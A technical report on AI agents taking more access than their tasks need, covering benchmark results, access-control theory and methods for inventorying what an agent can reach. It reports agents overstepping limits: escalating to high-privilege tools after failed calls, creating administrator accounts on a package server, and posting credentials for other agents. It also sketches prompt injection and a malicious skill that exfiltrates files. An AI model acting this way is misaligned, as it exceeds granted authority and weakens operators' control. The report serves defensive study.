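Models took the most excess access when the broader option was easier to use. In the email part of Li and colleagues' study, one tool counts the messages in a folder but has to be told which folder and account, while a much more powerful tool summarises the whole inbox and needs no details. In cases designed around this kind of difference, models failed 75% to 97.8% of the time. When a request made clear how much authority it needed, they failed to choose the right level of skill in only 3.3% to 16.7% of cases.

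Real software often has the same structure. A GitHub token that covers every repository is easier to set up than one limited to a single repository, and a general command line replaces dozens of specific tools. Developers choose these options for convenience, and a model that makes similar choices adds to the unneeded access.

Failed calls also had a strong effect. GPT-5.2, one of the most restrained models in Yang and colleagues' study, went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 of the 544 scenarios. It turned to one in another 13 scenarios after one narrow tool failed, and in 35 more after two failed, although a third was still available. More than 90% of its unnecessary escalations therefore followed an error. The errors were temporary and had nothing to do with privileges, so a retry or the third tool was a sensible next step.

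This resembles what happened at OpenAI, where agents turned to Artifactory after their normal route failed, and the PocketOS case, where a coding agent hit a credential mismatch and looked for another token. Errors are common in real systems, so a test in which every tool works the first time will probably make an agent look more careful than it is.

Vague wording was the third cause. Zhang and colleagues wrote precise, moderately specific and vague versions of each request, all requiring the same tools. Models were nearly perfect on the precise versions but called about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary on the vague ones. Offering more tools increased the excess until it levelled off at about 24 tools. Changing the randomness of the models' answers made no measurable difference, so the extra calls were not just occasional slips.

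Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of costs. Suppose that an agent estimates a probability θ that a request needs a certain tool. Leaving out a necessary tool has a cost *c*⁻, and calling an unnecessary one has a cost *c*⁺. Calling the tool is the better choice when

θ > *c*⁺ / (*c*⁻ + *c*⁺)

If leaving out a necessary tool counts as nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. A vague request makes many tools seem slightly relevant, so more of them pass that threshold. Training that rewards completed tasks and ignores unnecessary access would produce this kind of imbalance. The researchers present this threshold model as an interpretation and do not claim that it describes what happens inside a language model.

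### How far do simulated tools resemble real ones?

In all three studies, the researchers gave the model a list that included the excess tools, so no model had to discover a forgotten server or find a password in a file. The experiments show how models use listed tools that are broader than necessary, which deployed agents commonly have. They can't tell us how often an agent would search for access outside its list, as the agents at OpenAI did.

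The tools were also less realistic than those of a working agent. Li and colleagues only asked models to name their choices, and no tool ran. A model may be less careful when writing a list than when it is about to carry out a real bulk deletion. It may instead escalate more often on a real system, where it encounters more errors. Yang and colleagues came closer to real use by returning errors over several turns, but they acknowledge that simulated scenarios with a few interchangeable tools leave out much of the complexity of real deployments.

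The results also depend heavily on how researchers design the choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used unnecessary privileges in fewer than 10% of Yang and colleagues' scenarios but failed on 56.8% of Li and colleagues' tool choices. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues removed scenarios whose wording made the powerful tools look better, whereas Li and colleagues deliberately made broad tools easier to use. Li and colleagues also counted any tool outside the minimum set as excessive, even a fairly harmless one, while Yang and colleagues counted only tools with higher privileges.

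Some of the failures in Li and colleagues' study may reflect an unclear boundary between acceptable and excessive tools. In online shopping, none of the ten models matched the expected set of tools in more than 2.2% of cases, and several never did. The researchers take this as a sign that overlap between the tools made the minimum set hard to recognise. The answer key was not arbitrary, since two of the researchers checked the answers to 200 requests and agreed on 96.5%. But a user or developer with the same documentation might also have struggled to find the minimum set.

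The fail rates also include cases in which a model gave no usable answer. GPT-5.4 had the highest fail rate for choosing tools, at 66.6%, but in about a third of those failures it gave no usable answer. It chose excessive tools in 43.8% of cases, the lowest share of any model. Every model chose excessive tools in more than 40% of cases, so the overall finding holds, but the ranking of models is not reliable.

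Zhang and colleagues had human judges review 340 of the extra calls. The judges considered 71.2% unwanted, 17% neutral and 11.8% wanted. For precise requests, 93.3% were unwanted, compared with 63.9% for vague ones. Someone who asks vaguely about a trip may be glad to see the hotel booking along with the flight. The literal standard therefore overstates the problem somewhat, although most of the extra calls were unwanted.

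None of the studies included the leading models of late 2026, and newer models may do better. But larger models are not always more restrained. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in every setting Li and colleagues measured, while Claude Opus 4.7 mostly did better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### What makes models take less access?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from using privileges it doesn't need. When Yang and colleagues trained two small models this way, the models' scores on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the first model's use of unnecessary privileges fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the second's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A request to read a calendar is harmless, so learning to recognise harmful requests shouldn't be expected to change how a model handles it.

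Telling models to prefer narrow tools reduced the excess, but the effect weakened after failed calls. Training worked better. Yang and colleagues rewarded models for finishing with narrow tools and penalised early escalation, which cut the rate for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 64.9% to 27%, with little loss on tests of general ability. But the training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller with unfamiliar tools.

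Models can also review their own plans. Zhang and colleagues had models justify each planned call and then remove any that the request did not support. This reduced unnecessary access to private data by 43%, but the models left out slightly more of the tools they needed. When models only had to justify their calls, without removing any, they accessed more data than before, perhaps because a model can find a reason for almost any call.

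Models did best with a list of permitted tools that named only those the request needed. They called 0.96 times the minimum number of tools and still included 95% of the necessary ones. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, excess calls rose roughly in proportion. An approximate list therefore gives limited protection, and an exact one requires someone to know in advance what each request will need, as the researchers did because they had written the requests.

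## Can everything an agent can do be listed?

Even an exact list of permitted tools doesn't cover everything an agent can do. To get a full list, a developer has to work out which operations each credential and connection makes possible, and then what those operations make possible in turn. Computer scientists studied a version of this problem in the 1970s, when many users had begun sharing computers. They proved that no procedure solves it for every system, but found some systems for which it is easy. A developer can list everything that follows from a finite description of an agent's surroundings, but the list won't include anything the description leaves out.

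### The access matrix and the 1976 result

An access matrix is a table of who may do what. It has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over that object, such as the right to read, write or own it.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) added rules for changing the table. Each system has a fixed set of commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs a series of simple steps. Each step enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. In one example, a program called Sam creates two files, Code and Data. As their owner, Sam gives another program, Joe, the right to execute Code and read Data.

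A right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that didn't contain it before. Leaks can be harmless, as Sam's gift to Joe was. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can leak a given right. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects first, because otherwise the answer would be trivially yes, since an owner can always give a right away.

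"Protection in Operating Systems" proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a right can leak. The proof uses the access matrix, which records each subject's rights, to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape, and its rights over itself record the symbol on that square. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so none can predict every leak.

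Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the original paper, but its main result stands. They also showed that the result holds for the more practical question of whether one named subject can gain a right over one named object. According to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a Purdue University lecture, the problem remains undecidable even in systems that never take rights away.

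The result doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system, or even for a large class of systems. If a system can't create new subjects or objects, an algorithm can always decide whether a right will leak. But the problem is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and computing the answer may take impractically long.

The proof's main assumption is that a system can create new things without limit. Agents fit this assumption fairly well, because they can create accounts, servers, tokens and other agents. At OpenAI, agents created their own administrator accounts on the package server. No real system allows unlimited creation, so the theorem does not strictly apply to any deployment, but listing everything an agent can do is still difficult in practice.

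*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that quarantines each new resource until it has checked what the resource actually permits. For example, an agent allowed to spend $20 on one read-only cloud machine might pay correctly and receive the machine, but find that it comes with an administrator credential. In a test with 18 cases, the system let both harmless ones finish, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorised container. Because the general problem is undecidable, the system covers only types of resource that someone has registered in advance, and every use has to pass through it.

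### The take-grant model

According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose security an algorithm could decide in linear time, so a system twice as large takes about twice as long to check. Lipton and Snyder (1977) published such an algorithm in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*.

Their take-grant model is a graph in which arrows show the rights that subjects have over one another and over objects. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing it:

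- Take: a subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right that it holds.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
- Create: a subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up its own rights.

If the graph contains only subjects, a subject can gain a right exactly when another subject already has it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects the two. The arrows can point either way. In one of Snyder's examples, A can grant rights to C but can't take any from it. A creates a new object and gives C the right to put things in it. C puts a right over B in the object, and A takes that right from it. OpenAI's agents used the package server in much the same way when one of them posted Hugging Face credentials for others to pick up.

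The model assumes that all subjects cooperate. This is pessimistic for a company's staff but quite realistic for agents, since hundreds of them cooperated at OpenAI without anyone arranging it. A server that accepts any valid credential in effect cooperates with anyone who has a copy of one. Snyder also analyses theft, in which someone gains a right that its original holders never grant to anyone, although others may trick them into helping in other ways.

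The model's other main assumption, that every change follows the same four rules, doesn't hold for the systems agents use. GitHub, a cloud provider and a package server each have their own rules for accounts and tokens. A developer could translate these rules into take and grant arrows, but the fast algorithm would give the right answer only if the translation were correct.

### The confused deputy

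*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users ran a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. They could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its use, so the company had given it permission to write files in the compiler's home directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

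One user named the billing file as the compiler's debugging output file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the company's billing records.

The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not indicate to the operating system which one it was using. Checking for forbidden file names would have meant updating the compiler whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy instead recommends capabilities, which are references that identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and this user had none for the billing file.

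An agent can be a confused deputy, like the MCP servers that use one credential for every caller. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection this way, since the agent acts on text from a web page or email with the user's authority. They recommend tracking who passed authority to whom separately from where each piece of information came from. A tool belongs in both records. An email inbox, for example, is something an agent has permission to read and also a source of text from strangers.

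Capabilities would help less with an agent than with the compiler. The compiler's code fixes which capability to use for each output, whereas a language model chooses after reading the user's request and the stranger's text together. Capabilities still limit what the agent can do if it chooses badly.

### Calculating the reachable set

The reachable set is everything an agent can do according to a written description of its surroundings. The calculation starts with the declared operations and adds whatever each credential, network path or service makes possible. It repeats this step on the enlarged set until there is nothing new to add.

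The description consists of rules, each with one or more conditions and a result. For example, an agent that can read a repository containing a token and can also run commands can use the service that accepts the token. If *D* is the set of declared operations, the calculation is

*R*₀ = *D*

*R*ᵢ₊₁ = *R*ᵢ ∪ {*x* : some rule gives *x*, and all its conditions are in *R*ᵢ}

With a finite number of possible operations the calculation has to end, because every round except the last adds at least one.

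Many rules have two conditions, which an ordinary graph of arrows can't express. If an agent must be able to both read the repository and send a request in order to deploy, an arrow from "read repository" to "deploy" would wrongly mean that reading the repository is enough. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) therefore uses a hypergraph, in which one link can start from several points. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) proves that working out what an agent can do from this hypergraph is equivalent to evaluating a simple form of Datalog, a long-established logic language for databases. This means developers can use existing methods to update the result after a change without recalculating everything.

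The calculation avoids the 1976 result by fixing the possible operations in advance and assuming that the agent never loses an ability it gains. In reality, an agent that deletes a service can no longer read the service's logs. The reachable set is therefore everything the agent could do in some order, which may be more than it could do at any one moment.

### A coding agent with four declared operations

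Suppose a coding agent can read and write to a repository, run commands and install packages. Its sandbox has no direct internet access but can connect to three internal services: a package server, a metrics server that records how programs are performing, and a staging service where developers try out new versions.

| Round | Operation | What makes it possible | Remains after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
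| Declared | Read the repository | Declared tool | Yes |
| Declared | Write to the repository | Declared tool | Yes |
| Declared | Run commands | Declared tool | Yes |
| Declared | Install packages | Declared tool | Yes |
| 1 | Write to the package server | The package credential also permits writing | No |
| 1 | See what others fetched | The server shows its records to anyone who can read packages | Yes |
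| 1 | Query the metrics server | No login | Yes |
| 1 | Change the metrics server's settings | No login | Yes |
| 1 | Deploy to the staging service | Token left in the repository | No |
| 1 | Delete from the staging service | The same token | No |
| 1 | Read the staging service's logs | The same token | No |
| 2 | Send requests to outside sites | The package server passes them on | Yes |
| 2 | Read the database | Credential in the staging logs | No |
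| 2 | Write to the database | The same credential | No |

A developer who looked only at the declared tools would list four operations. The first round adds seven more and the second adds three. A third round adds none, so the total is 14.

Suppose the developer now makes the package credential read-only, and removes and cancels the token so that old copies stop working. The agent can no longer write to the package server or perform the three staging operations. Because it found the database credential in the staging logs, it also loses both database operations, which leaves it with eight operations.

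In this example, the agent can get the package server to send requests to outside sites, which may surprise the developer. It could use its write access to set up a new outside connection, or use an existing one whose name appears in the record of what others fetched. A read-only credential would block the new connection but leave the existing one usable. To prevent outside requests, the operators would have to restrict the server itself.

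A bare list of 14 operations wouldn't have revealed this. *ResidualAuth* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same reachable connections and still differ after someone withdraws a right, because only one has a second route. An inventory should therefore record every route to an operation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a scheme that applies this principle to shared agents by continuing access as long as at least one independent route remains valid.

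The count of eight applies to a fresh run. An agent that read the staging logs before the repair could still have the database credential, so the developer should replace it too.

### Why a shell defeats a list of tool names

In the example, the agent can use "run commands" to carry out ten operations that were not among the declared tools. A shell, the program that accepts typed commands, can start any software on the machine, including programs the agent has just written. Readers can therefore learn very little about the tool's effects from its name.

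Blocking a tool by name may also leave an agent able to do the same thing another way. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes a payment through the shell. A rule about payment tools doesn't apply because nobody has classified that command as a payment. The bug-fixing assistant that IBM's researchers attacked had a similar weakness, since some commands on its approved list could start other programs.

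Inspecting each program before it runs can't fully solve this. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always predict whether a model connected to a general computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Lists of allowed or forbidden programs can therefore give only imperfect protection. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete, like the access-matrix problem without creation.

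These results concern predictions of what an agent will do. An inventory covers what the agent could do, which is easier to establish. The people making it can assume the worst about the shell, that the agent will run any program, and list what the machine's files, credentials and connections would let such a program affect. In the example, they need to list only what each connected service would accept, not every possible command.

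### Unknown flaws and the network boundary

A rule can describe only a route that someone knows about. If OpenAI had used its package server's documentation to calculate what its agents could reach, the result would have omitted the flaw that gave them administrator rights. Tests can suggest how many entries a list lacks, but no calculation can identify what an undiscovered flaw would let an agent do.

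Restricting network access can still limit an agent's effects on other systems. Suppose a firewall lets the sandbox connect only to the package server. As long as the firewall and the sandbox hold, the agent can affect other systems only through that server, whatever program it runs and whatever flaw it finds in its own software. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) makes the related point that constraining everything an agent might do is difficult, but constraining its access to resources is more manageable.

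The boundary also has to account for the server's own connections. A cautious operator can assume that the agent controls every service it can contact, then list what those services can reach. The package server at OpenAI had an internet connection, so this method would have listed the internet as reachable by the agents before anyone knew about a flaw. If operators cut the server's connection and supply packages another way, a similar flaw has much less effect.

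This worst-case list will include many operations that no agent could carry out in practice. It is most useful for deciding which connections to remove, while the ordinary reachable set is useful for deciding which known permissions to fix. A firewall does not prevent harm within the services it allows. The agent in the example could still change the metrics server's settings, because the network permits the connection and the server requires no login.

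### FAVA and other permission graphs

A reachable set doesn't show whether an operation is appropriate for a given task. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that deleting a file may be routine cleanup or destruction of data, depending on who asked and why. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that a series of calls can also exceed what anyone intended, even though the agent has permission for each one. Several recent systems therefore build a graph of the current task and check actions against it.

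In FAVA, a language model turns the task and any available records into a structured description of the data, actions and conditions. Ordinary software converts this into a graph and attaches labels such as "secret", which follow the data from step to step. Before each action that has an effect, a logic solver checks the graph against the policy. It can enforce rules such as "never send secret data over the network" or "commit code only after the tests pass". If the action breaks a rule, the solver returns the path that would lead to the violation.

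*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2027) states that its guarantee begins only once the evidence is in the graph. If the model misses a condition in the instructions, the solver can't enforce it. The guarantee also requires every action with a security effect to pass through FAVA's gateway.

FAVA made the correct decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases. It stopped 98.9% of the unauthorised actions but allowed only 57.7% of the harmless ones, because it blocks anything that remains ambiguous. Even the 57.7% depends on two test sets on which FAVA made no mistakes. In the larger of the two, the benchmark itself supplied labelled evidence. On the other two sets, which contain 576 tasks, FAVA allowed almost nothing:

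| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked (of 504) | Harmless actions allowed (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| FAVA | 497 | 3 |
| AuthGraph | 132 | 66 |
| Keyword filter | 461 | 7 |
| Blocking everything | 504 | 0 |

Blocking every action would have scored slightly better than FAVA on these tasks. The solver worked well when the graph contained the right evidence, but extracting that evidence from ordinary language is still the weak point.

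AuthGraph compares a graph of what the agent does with a graph of what the user's request authorised. It let far more harmless actions through but missed most of the unauthorised ones. This comparison is tentative because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had no public version of AuthGraph and tested their own approximation. They also tested ActPlane, which enforces rules in the operating system. It can monitor files and programs but can't check, for example, whether a message is going to the right person. In one set of 190 cases, ActPlane blocked 69 of the 76 harmless actions, though the test relied partly on information it wasn't designed to use.

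Other graph methods address different parts of the problem. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) tracks authority as a user's instructions change, such as when the user approves a new travel date. Only confirmed answers from the user can add authority, so a model's reading of a vague request is not enough. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) looks for skills that pass inspection individually but are insecure when combined. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds its graphs from an agent's source code.

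More expressive rules also make a policy harder to check. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that if rules can use two counters that go up and down, no algorithm can always tell whether a policy forbids anything. A more restricted rule language avoids this problem and can still require a login before access or limit how much an agent sends to each recipient.

None of these graphs replaces an inventory, because each can check only the routes its designers have connected to it. Parkinson and colleagues use the term "coverage soundness" for the requirement that every route pass through the checking component, and consider it the most demanding assumption in their design. FAVA also has trouble with the shell, because it treats shell commands as one broad kind of action and doesn't trace what each command does inside the machine. In the coding-agent example, it might be unable to distinguish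 a command that runs the project's tests from one that uses the forgotten token to delete the staging service.

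## How is an inventory of an agent's actions built?

A reachable set is only as complete as the description it starts from, and much of that description has to be collected by hand. The result is an inventory, a written record of the agent's action surface that lists the purpose, owner and limits of each entry. A developer can build one in seven steps: fix the boundary, collect the declared tools, collect the credentials, map the network, list what each shared service can do, look for debug and admin interfaces, and give every entry an owner and an expiry date. Most steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a developer can list a service's functions only after learning that the agent can connect to it.

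### Fix the boundary

An inventory covers one version of an agent in one environment. A company may give the same model a read-only token in its product but a command line and several internal services in a research sandbox. These are different action surfaces and need separate inventories. The version matters because an update can add tools or switch on features already in the code, like the unreleased ones in Claude Code.

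The inventory should cover training and evaluation as well as products. Agents at OpenAI reached the package server from an internal evaluation environment, so an inventory of only the company's products could easily have left that server out.

Setting the boundary shows which deployments need an inventory, but it misses any that nobody has registered, such as an agent an engineer runs on a laptop with a personal token.

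### Collect the declared tools

A developer should check for declared tools in both the code and the running system. The code contains every tool that someone wrote, including those behind a setting that is off, while the running system shows which tools this particular agent receives. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that can connect to a running MCP server and collect its tool list without running any of them.

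Neither list shows what a tool does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, tested this with a malicious skill for OpenClaw, a personal assistant. They registered the skill as a weather lookup, but its code read sensitive local files and sent the contents to an outside address. A list of declared tools would have shown only a harmless weather lookup. To find out what another supplier's tool does, someone has to read its code or watch it run in isolation.

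### Collect the credentials and their actual rights

Credentials can be in the harness's settings, the sandbox's environment, the files the agent can read, and the MCP servers that act for it. The developer should check each credential's permissions at the service that accepts it. A credential's name or original purpose is poor evidence of which operations it allows, as OpenAI's "reader" credential and PocketOS's token showed. This check finds rights that no declared tool uses.

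Scanners can do part of the search. Agent Audit, a tool by Zhang, Nian and Zhao, looks for more than 40 known formats of keys, tokens and connection details. It lowers its confidence in matches from test and example files because those files contain many made-up passwords. This reduces false alarms, but developers also keep working test credentials in those files, so the setting can hide the kind of credential that people forget. When Zhang, Nian and Zhao evaluated the tool, one of the two flaws it missed was a credential in a text document.

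Searching the agent's own files for credentials will miss any that the agent could pick up later from a service's logs or a public dataset. It will also miss services that require no credential.

### Map the network

The developer reads the firewall rules and then tries to connect from inside the sandbox, since the rules may not match what the network allows. This finds services that don't require a login, such as the metrics server in the earlier coding agent example.

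The map also needs each service's own outgoing connections, which a test from inside the sandbox may not show.

### List everything each shared service can do

The inventory needs to list all of a service's functions, including those unrelated to the purpose the team installed it for. The developer goes through the service's documentation to find what the agent can read, write, list and delete with its credential. The developer also checks whether one user can see another's activity and whether the service will contact other systems on request. OpenAI's package server gave the company's agents both of these capabilities.

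This step misses undiscovered flaws and ordinary features with unexpected uses. For example, any service that lets one user create a folder and another see its name can carry messages, but no manual for a package server would list "send messages" as a function.

### Find the debug and admin interfaces

Each service may have a management API, a console, diagnostic pages or test accounts. It may also include a component with its own interface, such as Spring Boot Actuator in Zipkin. Scanners usually miss home-made consoles, so the developer also has to ask the people who run the service about them.

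Every new interface can lead to new credentials and connections, so the developer repeats the search until a round finds nothing new, as when calculating the reachable set.

### Assign an owner and an expiry date

The owner is a named person who can confirm that the agent is supposed to have the operation in the entry. For a shared service, this should be someone who runs it, because the agent's team may know only the function it uses. Looking for owners also turns up forgotten services, since nobody will claim them. An entry lapses on its expiry date unless the owner renews it, and where possible the agent's access should end the same day.

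An owner can renew an entry without looking at it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. An owner with hundreds of entries may renew them about as readily, which is one reason to keep the inventory short.

### The steps applied to the coding agent

The coding agent in the earlier example had four declared operations and a reachable set of 14. The steps would find them in this order:

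| Step | Operations added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Declared tools | Read the repository, write to it, run commands, install packages | 4 |
| Credentials | Write to the package server; deploy to the staging service, delete from it and read its logs | 8 |
| Network | None, but the developer learns of the metrics server | 8 |
| Shared services | See what others fetched, send requests to outside sites, query the metrics server | 11 |
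| Debug and admin interfaces | Change the metrics server's settings | 12 |
| Credentials again, in the staging logs | Read the database, write to the database | 14 |

A developer who did each step only once would stop at 12 and miss the database, which may be the most valuable thing the agent can reach.

### A record for the package server

In the list of declared tools, the package server appears only as "install packages". A useful record has one part for the service and one for each operation, or verb. The service part might look like this:

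| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service | Internal package server |
| Purpose | Supply software packages to sandboxes |
| Agent and environment | Coding agent, current version, development sandbox |
| Credential | Package credential, which also permits writing |
| Other users | Everyone else who installs packages from this server |
| Outgoing connections | Outside package sites |
| Debug and admin interfaces | Management API for accounts, which refuses this credential; others unknown |
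| Owner | A named engineer on the team that runs the server |
| Expiry | 5 March 2027, three months after the last check |

If the developer does not know whether there are other interfaces, the record should say "unknown", because a reader could take a blank field to mean that there are none.

The second part replaces "install packages" with what the agent can do:

| Verb | Effect | Route | Needed? | Who is affected | Can it be undone? |
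|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Download packages | Package credential | Yes | The agent's own sandbox | Yes, by discarding the sandbox |
| List | See what others fetched | Records open to anyone who can read packages | No | Other users | No, once the agent has seen it |
| Write | Add or replace files | Package credential | No | Everyone who installs from the server | Only until someone installs the file |
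| Fetch from outside | Make the server contact another site | An existing connection, or a new one set up with write access | Only for packages not yet stored | The outside site, and anyone whose data the request contains | No |

The record makes fixes easier to see, because each fix removes or limits a row or a route. For example, a list of approved package sites on the server would limit the existing outside connection.

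The "needed" column is the hardest to fill in. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that the permissions a task requires depend on how the agent chooses to do it. To find out why a program is slow, the coding agent could run the project's tests or query the metrics server, and only the second plan needs access to that server. Even a perfect method for finding the smallest set of permissions would allow too much if the agent's plan were intrusive. An owner should record which task needs an operation and whether the agent could do that task without it.

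### What does a bill of materials for agents record?

Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program and their versions. If someone discovers a flaw in a component, the company can look up which of its products use that component. Newer bills of materials for AI also list models and training data.

Component lists don't show what an agent can do. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of an agent that includes a browser library. A reader can't tell from that entry whether the agent can send email without approval, run commands or write to a repository. Two agents with identical components can differ greatly in the actions available to them if one holds a read-only token and the other an administrator's.

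The connections between components matter too. *AgentFlow* describes a program with two agents. One can only search the web, and the other has an email tool that requires approval. The first agent can hand its work to the second, so a web search can lead to an email. A component list would include both agents and both tools but omit the handoff and the approval rule.

AgentRiskBOM, Dutta and Moharir's format, records an agent's owner, purpose, version and environment, along with each tool's source, permissions and side effects. Other fields cover what the agent's credentials give access to, what it remembers, which actions need a person's approval, how agents pass work to one another, and what is logged. A field can be marked as unknown or not applicable, or can refer to an existing bill of materials. Companies don't have to include the credentials themselves or the full text of their prompts.

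Dutta and Moharir compared AgentRiskBOM with three older kinds of bill of materials on 16 types of information. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, and the others scored between 1 and 2. The gap reflects the purpose of the older formats more than the quality of the new one, because 13 of the 16 types concern agents or risk and none of the older formats has a field for them. A more informative result is that the researchers could describe 13 real open-source agents in the new format, filling in on average more than 75% of the fields in each group.

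They also made 33 changes to these descriptions, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified all of them. But they made every change in the record itself. If someone widens a token's rights without updating the record, the software has no change to detect. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations. A bill of materials for agents is a good place to store an inventory, but its contents still have to come from the seven steps.

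### Tools that read an agent's code

Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, can automate much of the search for declared tools. Agent Audit, from March 2026, starts with the functions developers have marked as tools. It treats their inputs as untrusted and traces them through each function. If an input reaches a dangerous call, such as one that runs text as code, Agent Audit issues a warning. It also checks MCP server settings files in nine formats for problems such as overly broad file access.

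Zhang, Nian and Zhao tested Agent Audit on 22 code samples with 42 known flaws, and it found 40 of them and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, raised no false alarms but found only 10 and 11 of the flaws. The choice of flaws accounts for much of the gap, because the researchers built the test set themselves and 22 of the flaws involved MCP settings or credentials, where Semgrep found just one. Agent Audit doesn't follow data from one function to another, and it checks JavaScript and TypeScript only for suspicious text patterns. It looks for flaws and doesn't try to list every operation, so it might produce no warning for a correctly written tool that deletes customer records, even though that tool belongs in an inventory.

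The AgentFlow tool, from July 2026, comes closer to producing an inventory. It recognises how five popular Python frameworks for building agents define agents, tools, memory and approval rules. It then draws a graph showing which tools each agent can call, which other agents it can hand work to and which data it can share. In 100 projects, it found 2,295 components and 1,008 links between them. An existing tool in the comparison listed 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, but no agents, tools or links.

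AgentFlow's developers also used it to look for cases where text in a prompt could influence a powerful tool, and it reported such cases in 238 of 5,399 projects. Two of the researchers checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path to the tool was real, but the operation was less powerful than reported. Thirteen involved file access that couldn't write or delete, seven involved read-only database queries, and five involved restricted calculators.

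The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. Most came from wrappers that developers wrote themselves or tools that the program attached while running. Custom code is a weak point for AgentFlow, as it is for internet scanners. AgentFlow also covers only Python and excludes finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw.

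AgentSecGraph, from October 2026 and described in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), works in the opposite direction. It first finds operations in the code that could affect security, such as deleting a file, then traces backwards from each one to see whether an input from the agent could influence it. The trace ends if the code replaces that input with a fixed value along the way. On an ordinary laptop, the tool found 23,866 such operations across 67 code repositories in 51 minutes.

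AgentSecGraph traced 41% of these operations to a possible input. The share was 84% for writing files, but 11% for calls to external tools and 2% for controlling a browser. An operation without a trace may be outside the agent's control, or the tool may have failed to trace it, so a developer can't safely leave it out of the inventory. The number of operations AgentSecGraph misses altogether is unknown. Cui compiled a reference list of 344 operations from two repositories to measure this, but independent review of the list is incomplete.

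Agent-BOM (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) combines information from an agent's code and settings with records of the agent at work. It represents the agent as a graph with two layers. One contains the agent's lasting parts, such as models, tools, skills and long-term memory. The other contains what happens during a task, including goals, decisions and actions. Links such as "reads from", "writes to" and "invokes" connect the two layers, so an investigator can, for example, trace a folder's deletion back to a false "maintenance rule" that an attacker planted in the agent's memory.

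The developers staged four attacks on OpenClaw and report that Agent-BOM reconstructed all of them. They don't give an error rate, and they knew in advance what each reconstruction should show. If the logs leave out memory or tool calls, the graph is incomplete. Records of real runs can reveal operations missing from an inventory, but they can't show that the inventory is complete.

The three static analysers share a larger gap, because code rarely shows what a credential permits once the program is deployed. AgentSecGraph recovered no privilege information for any of its 23,866 operations, and Cui notes that it doesn't try to infer permissions that depend on the deployment. For the coding agent, such tools might find the four declared operations and perhaps the forgotten token, but they would miss the package server's extra functions, because those depend on the server and its settings.

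### How finely should an inventory list actions?

An inventory that is too coarse hides important differences between actions. AgentSecGraph sorts operations into 12 categories. It separates reading, writing and deleting files but puts everything done to a database under "database access". An owner who approves that entry so an agent can produce a monthly report may also have approved deleting the customer table, and an entry for "run commands" is even broader.

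Listing every operation in the code, by contrast, includes too much. AgentSecGraph found an average of about 367 operations in each repository that had any. The count also depends on the version of the tool. An early version found 531 operations in five repositories, and a later one found 508 in the same code. An owner reviewing such a list would spend much of the time on differences unrelated to the agent.

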